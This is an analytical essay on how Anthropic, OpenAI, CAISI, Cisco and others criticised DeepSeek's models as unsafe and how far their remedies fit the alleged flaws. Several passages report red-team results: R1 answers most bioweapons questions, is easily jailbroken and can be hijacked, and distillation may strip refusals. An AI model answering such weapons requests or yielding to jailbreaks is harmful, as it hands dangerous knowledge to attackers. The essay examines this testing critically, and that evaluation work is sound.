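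Of the plan's instructions, only the one about Chinese models and party doctrine mentions publishing evaluations. CAISI therefore followed the plan fairly closely by reporting DeepSeek's flaws publicly and American companies' flaws privately. But the plan's reasoning is odd, because it also predicts that risks will tend to appear first in American models, as a "preview" of what adversaries will have later. On that view, American models most needed public scrutiny.

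Set beside the flaws that the critics alleged, their remedies fit unevenly:

| Critic | Alleged flaw | Remedy | Would it fix the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | R1 answers most bioweapons questions | Government testing of powerful models | No, but it would reveal the flaw |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | R1-0528 refuses only 4 of 24 such questions | Deny DeepSeek advanced chips, then expand government testing | No, though it might make later models weaker |
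| OpenAI | Beijing can demand users' data or manipulate the models | Keep such models out of allies' data centres | Largely, for people who use those data centres |
| Lutnick, introducing CAISI's report | DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak and hijack | Don't rely on foreign AI | Only for users who switch to a more secure model |
| Cisco and Enkrypt AI | R1 is easy to jailbreak | Add filters | Largely, for companies that add them |

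### Would fewer chips make DeepSeek safer?

Representative Stevens had asked Clark how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems". Clark began his answer with controls on chips. As evidence that they worked, he wrote that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and that Liang had admitted to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. Both points concern how capable DeepSeek's models can become. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests probably takes a small part of a developer's computing power, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be why R1-0528 refused so few. A company short of chips might even cut back on safety training first.

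There is still a reasonable argument for the remedy. Congress can make it harder for a company in Hangzhou to build a model that contains dangerous knowledge, even though it can't order the company to train its models to refuse harmful requests.

Amodei also gave ChinaTalk a safety argument for chip controls. Opponents of AI regulation in America often say that China will overtake the country if it slows down, and he thought they were "absolutely correct". If the two countries were level, he argued, neither could be careful without falling behind. But if America were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own models safe. He saw chip controls as a way to widen the lead without rushing, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

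This argument would apply even if DeepSeek's models refused every dangerous request. Amodei said he would have written nearly the same essay if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private and only sold access to the model. He had also called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, before R1 was released. Anthropic's position on chips therefore predated the bioweapons result, which gave the company another reason to mention when a member of Congress asked about safeguards.

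It is also uncertain whether the controls work. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Clark estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six, while CAISI later put V4 Pro about eight months behind. These estimates come from different tests, but they suggest that DeepSeek neither caught up nor fell far behind. They don't show what the controls achieved, since Washington changed its chip rules more than once between the two estimates.

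Amodei did suggest one way to address the missing safeguards directly. Anthropic publishes research on making models more reliable, and he told ChinaTalk he would "be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods". A company interested only in damaging a competitor would hardly offer to help fix its product. But Clark's September recommendations to Congress include nothing similar, even though sharing methods would probably have improved R1's refusals more than a ban on the H20 would.

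### Replies from China, open-model advocates and Nvidia

Amodei's interview spread quickly on Chinese social media, and ChinaTalk collected reactions in *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety was important but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused him of double standards for calling DeepSeek unsafe while inviting its engineers to America. Amodei had said that his "number one hope" was for them to come and work in the US, possibly for Anthropic, and that his second was for them to take the risks seriously, an order that made his warning seem less disinterested.

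A third account summarised Amodei's position as saying that containing China matters more than AI safety. Amodei would say he wants the lead partly for safety, but in practice both positions lead to the same chip controls. None of the commenters ChinaTalk quoted disputed the test result.

Beijing's replies were more general. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that it would never require companies to collect or store data illegally. But Lehane's complaint was about demands that Chinese law allows. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept", as Fortune (2026) reported. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have answered the charge that its models were a danger to national security, though its safety report in Nature is the closest thing to a reply.

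In America, the Internet Governance Project criticized OpenAI's filing one day after the date on the document. It accused the company of "neo-mercantilist" thinking, meaning that OpenAI wanted the state to protect and promote it as a national champion. The group pointed out that Lehane defined "democratic AI" partly as a free market with fair competition, but then asked the government to restrict a competitor. It also objected that OpenAI had not clearly distinguished DeepSeek's app from its downloadable model. Hartford later made the same objection to NIST's announcement.

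Lehane had said that DeepSeek was state-subsidized and the group flatly denied it, but neither gave evidence. High-Flyer's ownership of DeepSeek somewhat supports the group's denial but doesn't settle the matter, because a private owner can receive subsidies and a government can control a company it doesn't own.

Anthropic's most prominent opponent was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He argued that developers who wanted AI to be safe should build it in the open. The following month he visited Beijing and called DeepSeek's research "A-plus quality science" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Nvidia Boss Praises DeepSeek and Chinese AI in Beijing Visit*).

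Huang had at least as much at stake as Amodei. Nvidia had announced that same week that it would resume selling the H20 in China (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Huang says China’s open-source AI a ‘catalyst for progress’*, 2025). He later said that chief executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" and are "advocating for themselves", which is also true of chief executives who ask for less regulation of the chips they sell. TechSpot took his remark as an apparent reference to Amodei.

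Huang made his more specific arguments in 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a new panic about Chinese models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called it a "misconception" that a downloaded model gives Beijing a back door, because a company can run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. This is a good answer to the worry about data reaching China, but like Hartford's similar argument, it doesn't address hijacking. It also doesn't address criminals who download the model.

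Huang also argued that open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them and expose their weaknesses. DeepSeek's case partly supports this argument. CrowdStrike and CAISI could test bare copies of its models, but finding a weakness doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### The critics' answer

Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). A spokesperson said he had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and pointed out that he supported national transparency rules that would also bind Anthropic. Nvidia replied with a different accusation, of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

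The record supports Anthropic on transparency. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic welcomed most of it but wanted it to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing. It also criticised the administration for letting Nvidia sell the H20 again. A company that only wanted favours from the White House would have had good reason not to criticise that decision.

But this answers only part of the charge. A transparency law might burden Anthropic and would be hard to enforce against DeepSeek, but chip controls would hurt DeepSeek and do Anthropic very little harm. Anthropic was open about wanting America to win, and ended its response to the plan by hoping for AI built "by American companies, reflecting American values and interests". Amodei presented his own position as geopolitical, saying on ChinaTalk that he objected to authoritarian government and had nothing against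 Chinese people or researchers. He said he would think quite differently if China had liberalised.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Suppose a company would publicly call a competitor's model unsafe nine times out of ten if the model was unsafe, and three times out of ten if it wasn't. The accusation should then triple the odds that the model is unsafe. If the company would make the accusation nine times out of ten either way, it should leave the odds unchanged. A strong motive can therefore make an accusation worthless as evidence without making it false. People who dismissed the criticism of DeepSeek because of who made it treated worthless evidence as evidence of safety.

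A critic's motives matter much less when others can repeat its test. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to make R1 look safe, yet its own test found that jailbreaks usually worked when the model ran without a filter. Cisco's interest in selling filters is therefore little reason to doubt that R1 was easy to jailbreak. Motives matter much more for claims that nobody else can check, such as Anthropic's count of refusals on 24 secret questions.

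Motives can also distort the overall picture even when every published result is accurate. If a competitor tests ten models and announces only the worst result, its audience will think that model is more unusual than it is.

A safety claim deserves more trust as evidence, rather than positioning, if outsiders can check it and if the proposed remedy fits the flaw. It also deserves more trust if the critic admits facts that weaken its case, has run the same test on its own models, and held the same view before it had anything to gain.

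OpenAI's filing does badly on most of these. Its only evidence about harmful answers came from Cisco. Lehane's admission that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" doesn't count as a concession, because it made his requests seem more urgent. But his remedy fits the concerns about data and Chinese control reasonably well. Banning a model from a data centre would stop the centre's customers from relying on a model that Beijing might be able to manipulate.

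OpenAI's later conduct is harder to interpret. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Google and Meta in signing a letter against "premature restrictions on open models", according to the PC Gamer article *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI was among the companies lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. Perhaps OpenAI supports open models as long as they aren't Chinese. Lehane had written in 2025 that the world needed both open and closed models "on American rails", and by the time of the letter OpenAI had its own open model.

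Anthropic was much more willing to make admissions against its own commercial interest. In its March filing, it played down R1's capabilities and raised concerns about Claude's. It also put its 24 questions to its own models. The main weakness of its claims is that they are hard to check.

Anthropic's concern about biology also predated R1 by at least a year and a half. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks. His view of open models was fairly consistent too. He reminded ChinaTalk that he had told the Senate in 2023 that they were fine up to a certain scale, and R1 was apparently still below it.

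This shows that Anthropic didn't invent its concern to hurt DeepSeek. But the company may still have had a commercial interest in raising it, since it was already selling Claude in 2023 and presenting itself as the careful developer. Its concern was probably both sincere and good for business.

CAISI's claims are the easiest of the three to check, because it named the models it tested and used some public tests. Its instructions probably mainly influenced which subjects the report covered. A US agency ordered to look for party propaganda in Chinese models will find some, and nobody had ordered CAISI to publish a comparable study of political bias in GPT-5. But the order didn't determine the results. CAISI reported only a small gap in English, and in 2026 it published findings favourable to Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

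### Bans on government devices

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within three weeks of R1's release, mostly over concerns about users' data. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because it was dissatisfied with DeepSeek's explanation of how it was used. The next day, Texas banned the app from state government devices, and its governor accused the Chinese Communist Party of harvesting data. Taiwan and Australia soon banned government use, citing information security and national security. New York followed on 10 February, and its governor cited surveillance and censorship.

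The jailbreak and bioweapons tests can't have had much influence on the earliest of these decisions. Italy acted a day before Cisco and Enkrypt published anything, and Australia acted a day before Amodei's interview came out. None of the reasons concerned how readily R1 answered questions about weapons.

These bans were a fairly proportionate response to the worry about data, since a civil servant might type something confidential into the app. India announced that it would host DeepSeek's model on its own servers, which would let it keep the model and avoid most of that risk.

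Changing where the model is hosted doesn't remove political bias from its weights, though. ChinaTalk's collection describes tests by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism and propaganda. Its researchers tried DeepSeek's app, a version on an American company's servers, and smaller "uncensored" versions on their own computers, and reported signs of official propaganda technique in all three. When they asked R1 how many schoolchildren had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it praised the government's rescue work and gave no number. These results fit what CAISI later found in the downloaded weights, but they are only a few examples and don't measure how often this happens.

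### Continued adoption

The criticism doesn't seem to have deterred many businesses. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 American companies, including the coding start-up Cursor, were increasingly using Chinese open models to save money. DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, about 57 times as much. At that price difference, many companies can pay for a filter or accept some risk.

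The White House was then considering whether to make companies that use Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Liability would address the flaw better than chip controls in one respect, because it would give those companies a reason to add filters. But a rule based on nationality would miss American models with equally weak safeguards, such as Llama 3.1, and would burden companies that chose a fairly secure Chinese model.

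Quiroz-Gutierrez reported two reasons for the proposed restrictions: fear that China would use the models for surveillance, and concern that the models might threaten the survival of American AI companies. Limits on Chinese models would help protect those companies whether or not the models were safe.

### The copying accusations of 2026

The earliest American complaint about R1 was that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. Within days of the market crash, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, Fortune (2025) reported. Such training, called distillation, would have broken OpenAI's terms of service. Amodei told ChinaTalk at the time that he hadn't looked closely at OpenAI's evidence and couldn't say whether the accusation was accurate. DeepSeek later denied, during peer review of its Nature paper, that R1 had learned from reasoning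 examples generated by OpenAI's models.

A year later both companies made the accusation formally. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* noted that the memo also raised other national security risks.

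Eleven days after that, Anthropic made its own accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Still, 150,000 good examples could be useful, since DeepSeek had needed only about 800,000 to train the six smaller versions of R1.

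Most of this dispute is about property and contracts, but Anthropic added a safety claim. It wrote that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards," as quoted by CyberScoop. It also warned that people could use such models to develop weapons or commit cybercrime, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios went further, writing in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols," ASIS International reported.

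Anthropic's claim is plausible up to a point. A model trained on another model's output learns what that output shows. If DeepSeek collected Claude's answers about reasoning and coding, its model would pick up those skills, but the training data would contain few examples of Claude refusing a request, so the model might become more capable without becoming any safer.

But a developer who builds a model without copying also has to teach it to refuse, and whether the developer does so has little to do with where the other training data came from. V4 Pro later refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, so its safeguards were weak against jailbreaks but not missing. To show that distillation itself causes weak safeguards, someone would need to compare similar models trained with and without copied output, and none of the accusers appears to have published such a comparison.

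According to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that distillation supported the case for export controls because restricting chips limits both direct training and distillation. Export controls address distillation better than they address missing refusals, since a company needs chips to train on what it copies. But Amodei had already proposed them in January 2025, when he wouldn't vouch for the copying claims.

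By July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions over the alleged copying, and Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying an American model to build Kimi K3. Huang told Axios that learning from other AI systems was "fundamental to intelligence", and that the government should punish misconduct instead of banning models. For anyone who wanted Chinese models kept out of the American market, alleging theft was more convenient than arguing about safety, because sanctions for copying could apply even to a model that refused every dangerous request.
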